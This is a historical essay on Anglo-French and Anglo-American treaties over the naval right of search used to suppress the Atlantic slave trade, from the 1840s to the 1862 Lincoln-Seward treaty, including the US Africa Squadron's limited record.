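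Guizot thought the real cause was the crisis of 1840, which had revived an old distrust of Britain. The main evidence is the timing of French opposition. In 1831 and 1833 both the government and the opposition accepted mutual search without difficulty, and few people complained about it for the next ten years. By 1842 deputies were attacking the old conventions, whose terms had not changed, as well as the new treaty. Thiers's own change of position followed the same pattern. Blaming the crisis suited Guizot, because it made the revolt a reaction to Palmerston's conduct rather than to a treaty he had approved, but the explanation fits the evidence well.

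Suspicion of British commercial aims also contributed to the refusal, and Lefebvre's amendment mentioned commerce as well as the flag. A review of a book on French abolition published by the Académie des sciences d'outre-mer describes a belief that abolition was a British "Trojan horse", meant to cause an economic crisis and make France a second-rank power. That belief concerned slavery in the French colonies, which France had not yet abolished, but people could easily extend it to British officers stopping French ships.

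Historians cited in *Chained to History* give limited support to the French suspicion of British motives. Kenneth Morgan finds that the evidence does not support the claim that Britain abolished its own slave trade mainly for economic reasons. Richard Huzzey, however, sees British policy against slavery abroad as part of a wider assertion of imperial power. A French deputy in 1842 therefore had more reason to worry about British naval power, especially given the removal of the limit on cruisers, than about a plot against French merchants.

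Without the crisis of 1840, France would probably have accepted the treaty reluctantly, and Guizot might have been able to ratify it with a few added safeguards.

### Separate squadrons in 1845

After stopping the new treaty, the deputies called in 1843 for French merchant ships to return to "the exclusive surveillance of our flag". This meant ending the conventions of 1831 and 1833, under which British officers could still search French ships. Guizot replied that two countries could end a treaty in force by agreement or by war, and that he would not open negotiations until they had a chance of success. His ambassador had warned him that even asking for changes would cause a diplomatic break.

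In the meantime, Guizot tried to make the existing conventions more acceptable. Both governments had let several of the conventions' safeguards lapse. He got Britain to return to fixing the number of cruisers every year, to keep each cruiser to its own station and to accept nearly equal numbers of British and French cruisers. He also asked Aberdeen to choose polite officers and pay promptly for mistakes.

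Relations then improved. Queen Victoria visited Louis-Philippe at his château at Eu, in Normandy, in September 1843, and Aberdeen and Guizot discussed their disagreements during a two-hour walk in the park. Aberdeen said that Parliament would not compromise on abolishing the slave trade. When Guizot asked how many MPs belonged to the "saints", the religious opponents of slavery, Aberdeen answered that on this question they were all saints. Britain could therefore give up the right of search only in exchange for another way of stopping French slavers.

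Each government appointed a negotiator whom the other side could trust. Britain chose Stephen Lushington, the abolitionist lawyer who had argued for the French owners of *Le Louis* in 1817. France chose the Duc de Broglie, who had negotiated the convention of 1833 and defended mutual search in the upper house. The UK Parliament's *Convention between Great Britain and France* dates the agreement to 29 May 1845 and its entry into force to 6 March 1846.

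Britain and France each agreed to keep at least 26 warships off West Africa, between Cape Verde and a point about sixteen and a half degrees south of the equator. The two squadrons would cooperate, but only French warships would search French merchant ships and only British warships would search British ones. The convention was to last ten years, during which the search rights of 1831 and 1833 were suspended. The two governments would consider restoring those rights in the fifth year, and the rights would end permanently if they had not been restored by the end of the tenth. The governments never restored the rights.

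However, France did not give the flag complete protection. Under the instructions attached to the convention, a ship's flag was evidence of its nationality but not final proof. An officer with serious reason to suspect fraud could go aboard and check the papers. This was very close to the right of visit that Aberdeen claimed over ships under the American flag, but here the flag state had agreed to it. The French had objected to British officers searching their ships for slaves, but they could accept a short check that the ships were French.

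The new arrangement would work only if France kept enough ships on the coast. Twenty-six warships were an expensive replacement for the right they superseded. British officers had used that right against only sixteen French ships in the two years with good records. But the expense also made France's promise more credible, because a slaver that took French papers to avoid the British would still face a large French squadron.

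Neither mutual search nor the separate squadrons that replaced it dealt with merchants who supplied slave dealers without carrying slaves themselves. Jennings (2009) finds in *French Policy towards Trading with African and Brazilian Slave Merchants, 1840–1853* that French ships carried goods from France and Brazil that were meant for the slave trade. French governments condoned this business under both systems.

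## Joint cruising under the treaty of 1842

Under a treaty of 1842, Britain and the United States each kept warships off West Africa, an arrangement similar to the one Britain and France made three years later to police their own flags. The British and American navies were supposed to work together so that a slaver could not escape one of them by raising a flag that only the other could challenge. The idea of joint cruising came from two naval officers who had tried a bolder version in March 1840.

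### Tucker and Paine

Commander William Tucker of the British warship *Wolverine* and Lieutenant John S. Paine of the American schooner *Grampus* were both hunting slavers off West Africa. *Chained to History* quotes their agreement, which let either navy detain a ship under American colours if it was "fully equipped for, and engaged in, the Slave Trade". A ship that proved to be American property would be handed to the *Grampus* or another American cruiser, and one that proved to be Spanish, Portuguese, Brazilian or British would be handed to a British cruiser.

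An officer who stopped such a ship no longer had to know in advance who owned it, because one of the two navies would have authority over it. Tucker and Paine had in mind ships like the *Eliza Davidson*, which the British and Spanish Mixed Court of Justice condemned as Spanish a few weeks later despite its American papers.

President Van Buren's government declared the agreement void, saying Paine had no authority to negotiate it. The terms were also unacceptable to Washington. In February 1840 Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, had told Lord Palmerston that the United States could "never acquiesce" in a right of search and that its flag would protect everyone who sailed under it. A month later, Lieutenant Paine's agreement gave British officers the power to detain ships flying that flag. American Heritage's *Patrolling The Middle Passage* (2024) describes a milder bargain,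 in which the British left the search to the American captain, but the quoted terms let either navy detain ships.

### Webster and Ashburton

In December 1841 Lord Aberdeen told Edward Everett, Stevenson's successor, that Britain would send a special envoy to Washington to settle every dispute between the two countries. He expected the quarrel over boarding ships to be the hardest. The envoy, a retired banker named Lord Ashburton, arrived on 4 April 1842.

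Ashburton doubted that the Americans would concede a useful right of search, so he asked them what they would accept instead. Daniel Webster, the secretary of state, revived the plan the previous administration had disowned, but without the part that let British officers detain ships under American colours. He kept the cooperation between the two navies. The negotiators intended to consult Paine about how to carry it out. Ashburton told London that if the arrangement could be put into a treaty, it would be "the very best fruit of this mission".

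Ashburton had also tried to address the fear behind the American objections. In a despatch of 12 May, printed in *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty*, an annotated edition of the treaty, he wrote that whenever Americans discussed boarding at sea, they thought first of impressment in the next war. To reassure them, Webster had proposed that Britain promise not to take sailors from neutral American ships on the high seas, provided American merchant ships did not employ British subjects who had lived in the United States for less than five years. Ashburton saw little to lose, since he believed nobody in England thought impressment from American ships could happen again.

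Aberdeen refused on 3 June, saying that such a promise would amount to giving up the Crown's right to its subjects' services wherever they were. Ashburton replied that British negotiators had offered the Americans a similar promise in 1818 and nobody had thought they were surrendering a great principle, but he had to obey. After that, a clause allowing British boardings would have had little chance in the Senate.

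### One treaty and one vote

On 9 August Webster and Ashburton signed two documents. One settled the border with Canada, and the other dealt with the slave trade and extradition. The next morning President Tyler suggested combining them, and the negotiators did so the same day, keeping the earlier date.

Ashburton thought Tyler's reasons were sound but did not record them. One effect was that senators who disliked the slave-trade articles could no longer reject them without also rejecting the border settlement. The Senate approved the treaty on 20 August by 39 votes to 9, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. The vote therefore shows strong support for the treaty as a whole but is weaker evidence of what senators thought of sending a squadron to Africa.

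Senator Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri, who opposed the treaty, saw no reason to send American sailors to such an unhealthy coast unless "in excessive love of the blacks, it is deemed meritorious to destroy the whites". James Buchanan of Pennsylvania, the future president, also opposed it.

### What Article 8 required

Article 8 contained the naval agreement. According to the text in GovInfo's *A Treaty to settle and define the boundaries*, each country had to:

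- keep a squadron on the coast of Africa carrying at least eighty guns in all;
- use it to enforce its own laws, rights and obligations against the slave trade;
- give its commanders orders that would let the two squadrons act together when circumstances required;
- send the other government copies of those orders.

The squadrons were to be independent of each other. The article bound both countries for five years from the exchange of ratifications on 13 October 1842, and then until either chose to end it. In Article 9 they promised to press other governments to close their slave markets, because slavers could so easily avoid cruisers "by the fraudulent use of flags and other means".

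People called the arrangement joint cruising, although Article 8 did not use the phrase or require ships to sail in pairs. It also did not define the coast, set a number of ships, specify how long they had to patrol, or mention search or visit. Lewis Cass complained to Webster in October that Britain could still do whatever it had claimed to do before the treaty. Webster replied that a clause renouncing search would have been as out of place as one renouncing "the right of sacking our towns in time of peace".

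The treaty gave Britain no new power over American ships, as Webster said, but Cass was right that Britain had not given up its old claim. According to Carlisle, the British read Article 8 as conceding the right of search, and Tyler emphatically denied that it did. But Aberdeen claimed only the narrower right of visit in his dispatch of January 1843, and Webster rejected even that in March.

### Closing the gap with two ships

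*Policing the Seas*, a history of the two navies in the equatorial Atlantic, describes the plan as a division of work between warships cruising in pairs. The Americans would stop suspicious ships under the American flag, and the British would stop those of other nations. In practice, a patrol would go like this:

1. A British and an American warship sail together and sight a suspected slaver.
2. If it raises the American flag, the American officer boards it. He may search the whole ship, since he is policing his own country's flag.
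3. If the ship is American and he finds evidence of slaving, he seizes it and sends it to the United States for trial.
4. If he finds that it is really Spanish, he has no power to seize it, but the British officer beside him can do so under Britain's treaty with Spain.
5. If the slaver raises Spanish colours at the start, the British officer boards first and hands it over if it proves to be American.

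Changing flags, as the *Illinois* had done at Whydah, would no longer help a slave ship. Even if a ship's register was valid, an American officer could look for a private contract showing that a Cuban controlled it.

Joint cruising required the United States to keep enough ships where the slavers were to accompany the British ones. Its officers also needed orders to seize slavers and some confidence that American courts would support them. Without an American ship present, a British officer had no more authority to search a vessel flying the American flag than he had in 1840.

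### Eighty guns

The treaty measured each squadron by its guns, a poor measure of a patrol. American Heritage points out that slavers seldom fought. They relied on speed and trickery, and once caught they surrendered to a small schooner as readily as to a large frigate.

Either two frigates with forty guns each or ten schooners with eight guns each would satisfy Article 8. The table compares these two squadrons, assuming that each ship can watch fifteen miles of coast on either side and that the squadron must patrol 3,000 miles. Both distances are illustrative.

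| | Two frigates | Ten schooners |
|---|---|---|
| Total guns | 80 | 80 |
| Coast in view at one time | 60 miles | 300 miles |
| Share of the coast | 2% | 10% |
| British ships that could have an American partner | 2 | 10 |

A frigate's taller masts let its lookouts see somewhat farther, and it carried more men for raids in boats. Neither advantage comes close to making up for a difference of five to one. But a frigate was better for making an impression on a British captain who was bothering American merchants, so a government that cared most about protecting its trade could reasonably prefer one.

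The first American squadron included both large and small ships. The National Museum of the U.S. Navy's *Anti-Slave Trade Patrols* lists the frigate *Macedonian*, the sloops *Saratoga* and *Decatur* and the schooner *Porpoise*, under Matthew Perry. Britain and France avoided the problem of counting guns in their convention of 1845 by specifying a number of ships instead.

American Heritage says that the squadrons averaged eighteen British ships and four American ones from 1842 to 1857, but gives no source. The American figure is plausible, since Perry started with four ships and the squadron had about five in 1848. The British figure may be too low, because from 1846 the convention with France obliged Britain to keep at least 26 warships on the coast. Britain may not always have kept that many, however, and it withdrew ships during the Crimean War. In any case, the British had at least four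 times as many ships as the Americans.

So even if every American ship had been on patrol with a British partner, fourteen of the eighteen British ships would have been alone.

### Upshur's orders and a distant base

Abel Upshur, the secretary of the navy, chose Perry and assembled the squadron. He was a Virginia slaveholder and a committed defender of slavery. According to *Chained to History*, he told Perry that his main task was to protect American commerce and that suppressing the slave trade came second. Later orders also prioritized American trade and Liberia, the colony that Americans had founded in West Africa for free black settlers.

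Article 8 required orders that would let the squadrons cooperate, but it did not forbid a captain from spending most of his time visiting trading ports. He could still cooperate whenever he met a British ship.

The American squadron's distant base made matters worse. Its ships got their supplies in the Cape Verde Islands, about 800 miles from the Gallinas and more than 2,000 from the Congo. At an average of five knots, the voyage to the Congo would take about seventeen days each way. The British used Sierra Leone, close to the Gallinas, and the island of Fernando Po, near the slaving ports farther east.

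In the mid-1840s the American brig *Truxtun*, under an energetic commander, cruised on station for 181 of its 468 days in West African service (39 per cent). At that rate, an average American squadron of four ships would have had only one or two on patrol at any time along the whole coast.

Washington often called ships home long before their replacements arrived, and it withdrew others for the war with Mexico that began in 1846. American officers repeatedly asked for steamers, which could catch a fast sailing ship when the wind dropped. The British sent steamers to the coast early, but the Americans got none until 1859. Andrew Foote, who commanded the brig *Perry* there, wrote a book in which he protested the restrictions on the squadron's officers. A young lieutenant described the work as sending "gallant ships to chase shadows in a deadly climate". His complaint about the climate was less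 fair, because American ships usually stayed far enough from shore to avoid most of the mosquitoes. British crews took greater risks by blockading the slaving ports closely and sending boats up the rivers, and many of them died of disease.

The crew of the American merchant ship *Mary Ann* learned in 1848 how thin the patrol was. They had apparently signed on for an ordinary trading voyage, but when their captain took them to the Gallinas, they realised that he meant to buy slaves. They put him ashore and sailed along the coast looking for an American warship to surrender to. Finding none, they took the ship back to New York. The court there accepted that they had good reason to treat the *Mary Ann* as a slaver, but still made them forfeit their wages for the voyage.

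### The *Truxtun* and the *Ardent*

On one occasion, in March 1845, the plan worked almost exactly as intended. Commander Bruce of the *Truxtun* sent two boats and 27 men up the Rio Pongo, north of Sierra Leone, to join a raid with Commander Russell of the British steamer *Ardent*. The *Truxtun*'s boats captured an American slaver, the *Spitfire* of New Orleans, and the *Ardent*'s boats captured a Spanish one, the *Dos Hermanos*, so each navy took the ship it had authority to seize.

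While the boats were away, the *Ardent* fired at an American brigantine to make it stop. The shot could have caused a diplomatic protest, but Bruce did not object, and the two commanders inspected the ship together. The *Ardent* then towed both prizes and the *Truxtun* to Sierra Leone. An American crew took the *Spitfire* home, and its captain stood trial in Boston.

The raid shows that the two navies could cooperate without a right of search. But such cooperation required an American ship in the right place and a commander willing to use it, and the squadron seldom had both.

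### Could an American officer seize an empty slaver?

The United States had signed no treaty with an equipment clause, and accounts differ on whether its own law let officers seize a ship for its fittings alone. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Navy, the American Act of 1807 already allowed the navy to seize any ship that looked fitted out for slaving. American Heritage describes a more gradual change, in which courts came to condemn ships for their equipment alone if the evidence was strong enough.

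American law allowed an officer to seize a slave ship with no captives aboard. The Act of 1807 forbade anyone to fit out a ship for the trade in an American port. An Act of 1819 was more useful off Africa, because it let the president send warships to seize American ships intended to take captives on board, as well as those that had already done so. In *United States v. Morris* in 1840, the Supreme Court held that a ship sailing to Africa to fetch slaves was already employed in the trade, so its captain could be guilty before he had loaded anyone.

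The lower courts also condemned empty ships. In 1839 the British warship *Dolphin* stopped the *Catherine*, a Baltimore-built ship owned in Havana, although it was flying the American flag. The British found 570 wooden spoons, about 350 pairs of handcuffs and numbered planks for a slave deck. The captain kept one logbook in English and another in Spanish, and had written instructions for deceiving a boarding officer. The British sent the ship to New York, where a court condemned it. A court also condemned the *Porpoise*, the brig that Henry Wise had seized at Rio, which carried goods and crews for slavers but had no slaving equipment on board.

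Unlike the equipment clause, American law did not make the owner prove his innocence, so the government had to persuade a court that the evidence as a whole showed an intention to buy slaves. An officer who found too many water casks and nothing else could seize the ship, but he might well lose the case.

### Captures and trials

Donald Canney's history of the squadron lists 36 captures between 1843 and 1861. *Chained to History* quotes him calling the average of one capture every six months "inexcusable". Half of the captures came after the summer of 1858, and in the years up to 1857 the squadron captured one slave ship about every ten months.

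| Years | Slavers captured |
|---|---|
| 1843–1844 | 1 |
| 1845–1846 | 8 |
| 1847–1849 | 1 |
| 1850 | 3 |
| 1851–1854 | 4 |
| 1855–1857 | 1 |

Ten of these eighteen captures were in the south, around Cabinda, the Congo and Ambriz, which were the longest voyage from the squadron's base. Three were in the harbour of the base itself, at Porto Praya.

Seven captures came within eleven months in 1845 and 1846, soon after Charles Skinner replaced Perry. Perry had taken only two slavers in about two years, under the same treaty and from the same distant base. The difference suggests that commanders had some freedom to pursue slavers if they wanted to, though a few captures could have been luck. *Chained to History* finds that southern officers made captures at least as efficiently as northern ones. It is right to put most of the blame on Washington, but the government's orders do not explain everything.

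Slavers also disguised their nationality from American patrols. When an American warship approached, a crew with two sets of papers raised Spanish colours, and a Spanish "passenger" took over as captain while the American captain hid. One American commodore concluded in the 1840s that the American flag had disappeared from the slave trade off West Africa, probably because the American slavers he saw were flying other colours. American naval captains sometimes responded by approaching under the British flag, hoping that a slaver would raise American colours to protect itself.

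According to the National Museum of the U.S. Navy, only 19 of the 36 captured crews went to trial, and very few of the men were convicted. Captains usually stayed in jail only until someone paid their bail, which was low enough for them to forfeit it and disappear. When a court condemned a slave ship, agents for its former owners often bought it back.

The British complained to Washington throughout these years. In 1844 their minister gave the State Department evidence of American ships in the Brazilian trade. In 1847 Palmerston, again foreign secretary, wrote that only "more active measures of prevention" by the American government could stop the abuse. He did not blame its naval officers.

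### Did British visits stop?

*Chained to History* claims that Britain did not try to exercise the right of visit over American ships for about fifteen years after the treaty. This would mean Article 8 achieved something important even if the Africa Squadron caught few slavers.

The evidence suggests that British visits became fewer or more careful but did not stop. The *Ardent* forced an American ship to stop in 1845, though with an American officer's approval. In 1850 an American inquiry was examining ten ships that the British had detained while the ships were flying the American flag. *Chained to History* itself quotes the historian Hugh Soulsby, who wrote that British cruisers captured many slavers with no right to fly the American flag and that every mistake brought American complaints.

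British captains had orders to leave American ships alone unless they were confident they could prove the ships were slavers. Such orders would have reduced the number of stops involving honest traders, who caused the captains the most trouble. A slaver with false papers was less likely to ask Washington for help, although the owner of the *Iago* had done so. Carlisle's narrower claim, that the dispute lay dormant for some fifteen years, fits the evidence better. Visits could continue during that time without causing a diplomatic crisis.

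### A weak patrol and fifteen years of quiet

Canney concludes that "the squadron was not a success". Don Fehrenbacher, a historian of slavery and the American government, called American policy at this time "essentially gestural, aimed primarily at screening American commerce from British interference". Both judgments are fair if the aim was to stop slavers from using the American flag. Eighteen captures in nearly fifteen years were too few to make flying the flag risky for slavers, and their crews had a good chance of avoiding trial even if the navy caught them.

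But Upshur had given the squadron a different aim, which was to protect American trade. American merchants did suffer less British interference after 1842, though the squadron was probably not the main reason. With one or two ships on patrol at a time, it could rarely have been close enough to help when a British officer boarded an American ship.

Carlisle attributes the quiet mainly to other changes. The treaty settled the border dispute in Maine, which had been the most likely cause of war. The hot-tempered Stevenson had gone home, and Everett was less inclined to make a formal protest over each boarding. Britain also had problems elsewhere and did not want a war that would expose Canada to invasion.

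Palmerston returned to the Foreign Office in 1846 and the dispute stayed quiet for another eleven years, so the change of diplomats cannot fully explain the calm. He had been the most aggressive defender of British boardings, but he now mostly pressed Washington to enforce its own laws. That was a reasonable demand, because under Article 8 the United States had accepted a duty to police its flag. The article also allowed American governments to answer renewed British requests for a right of search by saying that they already had a squadron on the coast.

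## From the boardings of 1858 to mutual search in 1862

In the spring of 1858, British warships stopped ships flying the American flag near Cuba, where American merchant ships passed every day. The United States protested, and by the middle of June the British government had announced it had no right to board American ships in peacetime. Less than four years later, the United States granted Britain a right of search by treaty.

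### Steamers off Cuba

Boardings had caused little trouble for about fifteen years. Carlisle gives several reasons why the quarrel came back. Slave prices had risen in Cuba and the United States, and newspapers estimated that traders were fitting out between 40 and 85 American-built ships a year. The Royal Navy now had steamers to chase these ships, and Britain had sent part of its antislavery squadron from Africa to the West Indies.

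The move to Cuba probably did the most damage. According to Hansard, Seymour FitzGerald, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, told the Commons that the ships off Cuba were "upon the highway of American commerce". There was less trade off Africa, so a suspicious ship was easier to pick out.

An officer equally good at spotting slavers in both places would therefore make far more mistakes off Cuba. If he boarded nine in ten slavers and one in ten honest ships, then out of 30 slavers and 70 honest ships off Africa, he would board 27 slavers and 7 honest ships. Out of 10 slavers and 990 honest ships off Cuba, he would board 9 slavers and 99 honest ships. These numbers are invented, but on a busy route even a small error rate would have angered many American captains.

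Lewis Cass, who had campaigned against British searches from Paris in 1842, was now secretary of state under President James Buchanan. Vice-President John Breckinridge found searches in the West Indies especially offensive because he considered the region an "American sea". Carlisle also suspects that slave traders exaggerated their complaints, when some people in the slave states wanted to make the Atlantic trade legal again.

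On 14 May the Senate asked for information about the searches. Five days later Buchanan sent it reports from the State and Navy departments with his *Message to the Senate on Interference with Vessels*. At the end of the month Senator James Mason of Virginia reported for the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee had been considering whether the president needed new laws to protect American ships against "British aggression", a phrase Mason's *In the Senate of the United States* quotes from the Senate's resolution.

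### How bad were the boardings?

Carlisle gives what he calls a partial list of fourteen ships that the British visited or searched in 1857 and 1858. Five were off West Africa and five were in the West Indies, where the *Styx* stopped three. A New York newspaper counted 32 American ships that it said the British had improperly detained and searched.

FitzGerald answered the newspaper on 18 June by reading out what some of the captains had said. On 2 May an armed British boat had come alongside the brig *Charles F. O'Brien* in the Cuban harbour of Sagua la Grande. The officer boarded without asking permission and asked for the ship's papers. When the captain told him they were at the American consulate, the officer left without searching the ship. Another British officer boarded the *Escort* south of Cuba, asked where it had come from and where it was going, and offered his help. Its captain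 said the officer didn't seem to care whether the hold was full of captives. The *Pulaski* had only answered a hail from a steamer. The captain of a fourth ship, which the British had not troubled, thought two-thirds of the stories were invented.

FitzGerald chose examples that suited him, and he admitted that the government still had no official information about what had happened. But American captains had no obvious reason to flatter the Royal Navy, so their accounts suggest that the newspapers had exaggerated. The visits also seem to have been of little use. The officer who visited the *Escort* did not ask for its papers, so he could not have found out whether it was American. The officer who boarded the *Charles F. O'Brien* learned little more, because its papers were on shore.

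### Cass's policeman

Cass had already written the main American statement on 10 April, in a note to Lord Napier, the British minister in Washington. Carlisle quotes the note's denial that foreign cruisers had any right, "for any purpose whatsoever, to enter their vessels by force in time of peace". Cass wrote that no independent country could let a foreign officer take command of its ships, examine their papers and send them in for trial.

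In the same note, Cass was more accommodating about false flags. He agreed that a ship could not claim the protection of a flag it had no right to fly. He compared the boarding officer to a policeman with a warrant to arrest a man he has never met. The policeman has to decide for himself whether he has found the right person, and although the arrest is lawful if he has, he is responsible for any mistake.

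Cass then softened the rule for honest mistakes. If an officer had just grounds for suspicion, behaved properly, did no harm and left peacefully once he saw his error, Cass wrote, "no nation would make such an act the subject of serious reclamation" (a formal demand for redress).

This brought Cass much closer to the British position. Daniel Webster had objected in 1843 that an officer's right to stop a ship could not depend on something he learned only by stopping it. Cass avoided this difficulty by giving the officer no right at all. He held that a mistaken boarding always wronged the United States, but that the United States would overlook it in some circumstances. The American government would decide whether the officer's grounds had been good enough, so he could not know in advance whether a mistake would be excused.

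### What Britain gave up

The Conservative government that received Cass's note had come to power only in February 1858, and most of the policy it had to defend was Lord Palmerston's. It asked its law officers whether a right of visit existed. FitzGerald told the Commons on 18 June that they had answered that in peacetime Britain had "no right of search or visitation whatever". He said the government would not delay a minute in admitting it.

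He then read out Cass's passage on false flags and mistakes, and said Britain would instruct its officers to follow it. The Admiralty had already told captains off Cuba to be more careful, and ministers were considering whether to withdraw the squadron from those waters. FitzGerald added that the American government had originally suggested the patrol off Cuba, although neither side had foreseen the objections to it.

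The table compares the new position with the rules that Lord Aberdeen had set out as foreign secretary in 1841.

| | Aberdeen's rules of 1841 | From June 1858 |
|---|---|---|
| An officer suspects that an American flag is false | He has a right to board and check | He has no right to board, but may do so at his own risk |
| The ship proves to be a Spanish slaver | He may seize it under the treaty with Spain | He may seize it under the treaty with Spain |
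| The ship proves to be American | He leaves, and Britain pays for any loss | He has wronged the United States, and Britain apologises and pays for any loss |
| He had good grounds and did no harm | The United States has nothing to complain of | The United States has a complaint but will not press it |

Britain thus gave up its claim to a right to board American ships but continued most of the practice. The change mattered most to an American captain who refused to stop. If the British had no right to board his ship, he had no duty to let them, and a British officer who used force against him would find it harder to claim he had done no harm.

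George Dallas, the American minister in London, announced at an Independence Day celebration that Britain had finally settled the question. On 26 July the House of Lords discussed what Britain had given up. According to Hansard, Lord Lyndhurst, a former lord chancellor, argued that it had lost nothing because the right had never existed. He said that no writer on international law had asserted it and no court had upheld it. He also agreed with Webster that a visit was really a search.

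Lord Malmesbury, the foreign secretary, said he had abandoned both visit and search. Aberdeen, by then out of office, said he could not understand what anybody had given up. He believed he had already renounced any right over American ships, and had only ever claimed a right to find out which ships were American. He thought Cass had put the case with perfect fairness, in the very words Aberdeen himself had used. Aberdeen was slightly overstating the agreement, since he had claimed a right to check the flag in his notes and Webster had rejected it. But the two governments now differed mainly over whether to call the same boarding a right or a forgivable wrong.

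### The search for an agreed check

In return for his concession, Malmesbury asked that every navy carry identical instructions for checking a suspicious flag, and France agreed to consider them. One British suggestion was that a warship send a boat alongside the suspected ship and ask the captain to hand down his papers, so that no foreign officer would board. The United States rejected it. The Spectator of 1 January 1859 mocked Malmesbury for thinking he had abandoned a right that never existed, and called his request for an arrangement "humble but fruitless".

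Cass explained why in a long dispatch to Dallas in February 1859, which Dallas had orders to read to Malmesbury. *Chained to History* reports that Cass thought people greatly overrated the right of visit. He argued that the way to end the trade was to close the Cuban market, which Spain could do if it wanted to and which Britain was better placed than the United States to demand. Every civilised country had to suppress crime within its own jurisdiction, but it "fully meets its responsibility when it fairly adapts its measures to the circumstances", and it had to judge those circumstances for itself. He said the United States would never hand its police power at sea to another country.

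His point about Cuba was sound, because slavers would have had little reason to sail there if they could not land captives. It was also convenient, since it left Spain to solve the problem and Britain to negotiate with Spain. Lord John Russell, who became foreign secretary that summer, replied in effect that Spanish officials in Cuba were corrupt at every level and that protests to Madrid achieved nothing.

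Cass still tolerated honest mistakes after the dispute. Carlisle finds Cass's comparison with policemen in a New York newspaper of 10 February 1859. An officer who wrongly boarded an American ship needed to have had reasonable suspicion, and his government owed damages for the delay and a full apology. But if the search revealed a false flag, the United States would not object.

### The *Rufus Soule*

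On 11 or 12 October 1858 the British steamer *Viper* caught the brigantine *Rufus Soule* off West Africa. Lieutenant-Commander Austin Hodkinton examined the ship, removed the crew and burned the vessel. He later put the men ashore on a beach, where an American warship picked them up. The news reached the United States in February 1859, and the *New York Times* reported it under a headline that put "British Outrage" in quotation marks.

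The captain had thrown his papers overboard. Hodkinton took this as proof that they were fraudulent, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it. If the captain had held valid American papers and carried nothing suspicious, he could have shown Hodkinton the register and been let go, perhaps with a later apology.

For a captain with something to hide, throwing away his nationality could be the sensible choice. It depended on whom he expected to deal with next:

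- If he kept his American papers and they satisfied the British officer, he saved both the ship and himself.
- If he kept them but an American warship took over the case, he could stand trial at home, possibly for his life.
- If he had no papers, no government was likely to claim the ship. The British could take or destroy it, but they would probably let him go, as slaver crews had found in the 1840s.

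Under the third choice, the owner lost his ship and the captain went free. A captain who did not own the ship had good reason to make it once he thought the papers would fail. Sinking the papers also destroyed evidence that might have led a prosecutor to the owner or to the American who had lent his name.

Hodkinton's conduct is harder to judge. By burning the ship, he destroyed the best remaining evidence of what it was. If the *Rufus Soule* was American, he had burned an American ship without a trial, which was far more than Cass had offered to forgive. But neither government pushed the matter to a crisis, and the American press soon turned to John Brown's raid.

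### Buchanan's patrols, 1859 to 1861

Buchanan refused British help but greatly improved the American patrol. By the end of April 1859 Cass had promised to send two steamers to Africa and three to Cuban waters. *Chained to History* quotes the historian Don Fehrenbacher, who called this "the strongest attack on the slave trade ever launched by any administration". Fehrenbacher thinks Buchanan wanted to answer British criticism of American motives, and perhaps to distance himself from the more extreme defenders of slavery at home.

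Isaac Toucey, the secretary of the navy, ordered William Inman, the commander of the Africa Squadron, to have American ships cruise with British ones as far as possible, so that each navy could stop the abuse of its own flag. Webster and Ashburton had intended this in 1842. But Toucey also told Inman that the government did not regard suppressing the trade as "their paramount interest nor as their particular duty". It would not sacrifice any American right for that purpose or expose honest American traders to harassment, and Inman was to be very cautious on that point.

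Inman's orders were similar in spirit to those Abel Upshur gave Matthew Perry in 1843, but the results were much better. *Chained to History* reports that American seizures rose from an average of one a year to fifteen in 1860. Carlisle, following Du Bois, counts twelve ships in 1859 and 1860 with more than 3,000 captives aboard in all. The two figures differ slightly, probably because they cover different ships, but both show a large increase. Carlisle's count averages at least 250 captives per ship, so the navy was catching loaded slavers and not just empty ships with a suspicious number of water casks.

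The increase also weakens the old excuse that a separate American patrol could not work. With steamers and a government that wanted captures, the patrol could catch many slavers, though only where an American ship was present.

Russell proposed that representatives of the United States, Britain and other powers meet in London to consider how to check the growth of the slave trade. Cass, who had already ruled out any right of search in peacetime, refused in April 1860. He saw no practical advantage in a meeting and said that American policy was to stay out of such conferences. Hansard records that in June Russell referred in the Commons to attempts to excite American jealousy over the right of search. He clearly did not expect the Americans to change their minds.

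### Why Lincoln and Seward agreed

The Civil War changed American interests at sea. From 1861 the Union navy blockaded the Confederacy and regularly stopped neutral merchant ships, many of them British, under the belligerent right of search. These searches left the United States badly placed to object to searches of its own ships.

Abraham Lincoln's government had also just been embarrassed in a dispute over the right of search. On 8 November 1861 Captain Charles Wilkes of the USS *San Jacinto* stopped the *Trent*, a British mail ship, and took off two Confederate diplomats. One was James Mason, the former senator who had reported on British aggression three years earlier. Britain demanded their release and prepared for war, and Lincoln's government let them go.

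On 22 March 1862 William Seward, the secretary of state, wrote to Lord Lyons, Napier's successor in Washington. He said that the patrols off Africa were inefficient and that the Union had needed to withdraw a considerable part of its own force to fight the rebellion. He asked whether Britain would like to negotiate a new convention. Lyons said yes the same day. Less than a week later he sent Russell a draft, objecting only that the agreement would last just ten years. Lyons and Seward signed it on 7 April, and the Senate approved it unanimously by 24 April.

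This was very quick, given that the United States had refused mutual search since 1818. Lyons's reply on the same day suggests that he and Seward had discussed it beforehand. *Chained to History* says that Seward wrote the draft, but much of it came from older British treaties. The draft's table of damages begins with £5 a day for a ship of up to 120 tons, the rate in Britain's 1817 treaty with Spain.

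Seward's stated reason was true, because without warships off Africa the United States had no other way to police its flag there. But he could have sent the ships back to Africa after the war. His more urgent reason was to discourage Britain from helping the Confederacy. British governments of both parties had wanted mutual search for more than forty years, and agreeing to it would make it harder for any of them to side openly with a slaveholding republic. Lincoln and Seward probably also wanted to end the slave trade for its own sake, as *Chained to History* concludes.

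The Senate's unanimity had a simpler cause, which was that most of the southern senators had left.

### Who could search, and where

Like Britain's earlier search treaties, the *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* limited the right of search to specially authorised warships and, normally, to officers of at least lieutenant's rank. The officer showed the merchant captain his instructions and gave him a signed certificate stating his rank, his ship and the purpose of the search. If everything was in order, he recorded the search in the merchant ship's log and let the ship go.

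A warship's commander could search a ship only if he had reasonable grounds to suspect that it was slaving, was fitted out for slaving, or had been slaving earlier on the same voyage. If the ship was sailing with a warship of its own country, the commanders of the two warships searched it together.

The right applied within 200 miles of the African coast, south of 32 degrees north, and within thirty leagues of Cuba. Thirty leagues is about ninety nautical miles, far enough to reach the Florida Keys at the narrowest part of the strait. The treaty excluded ports and territorial waters. An American slaver in mid-Atlantic was still safe from the British, but it had to pass through the African area to load captives and the Cuban area to land them. The two governments enlarged the search area in 1863.

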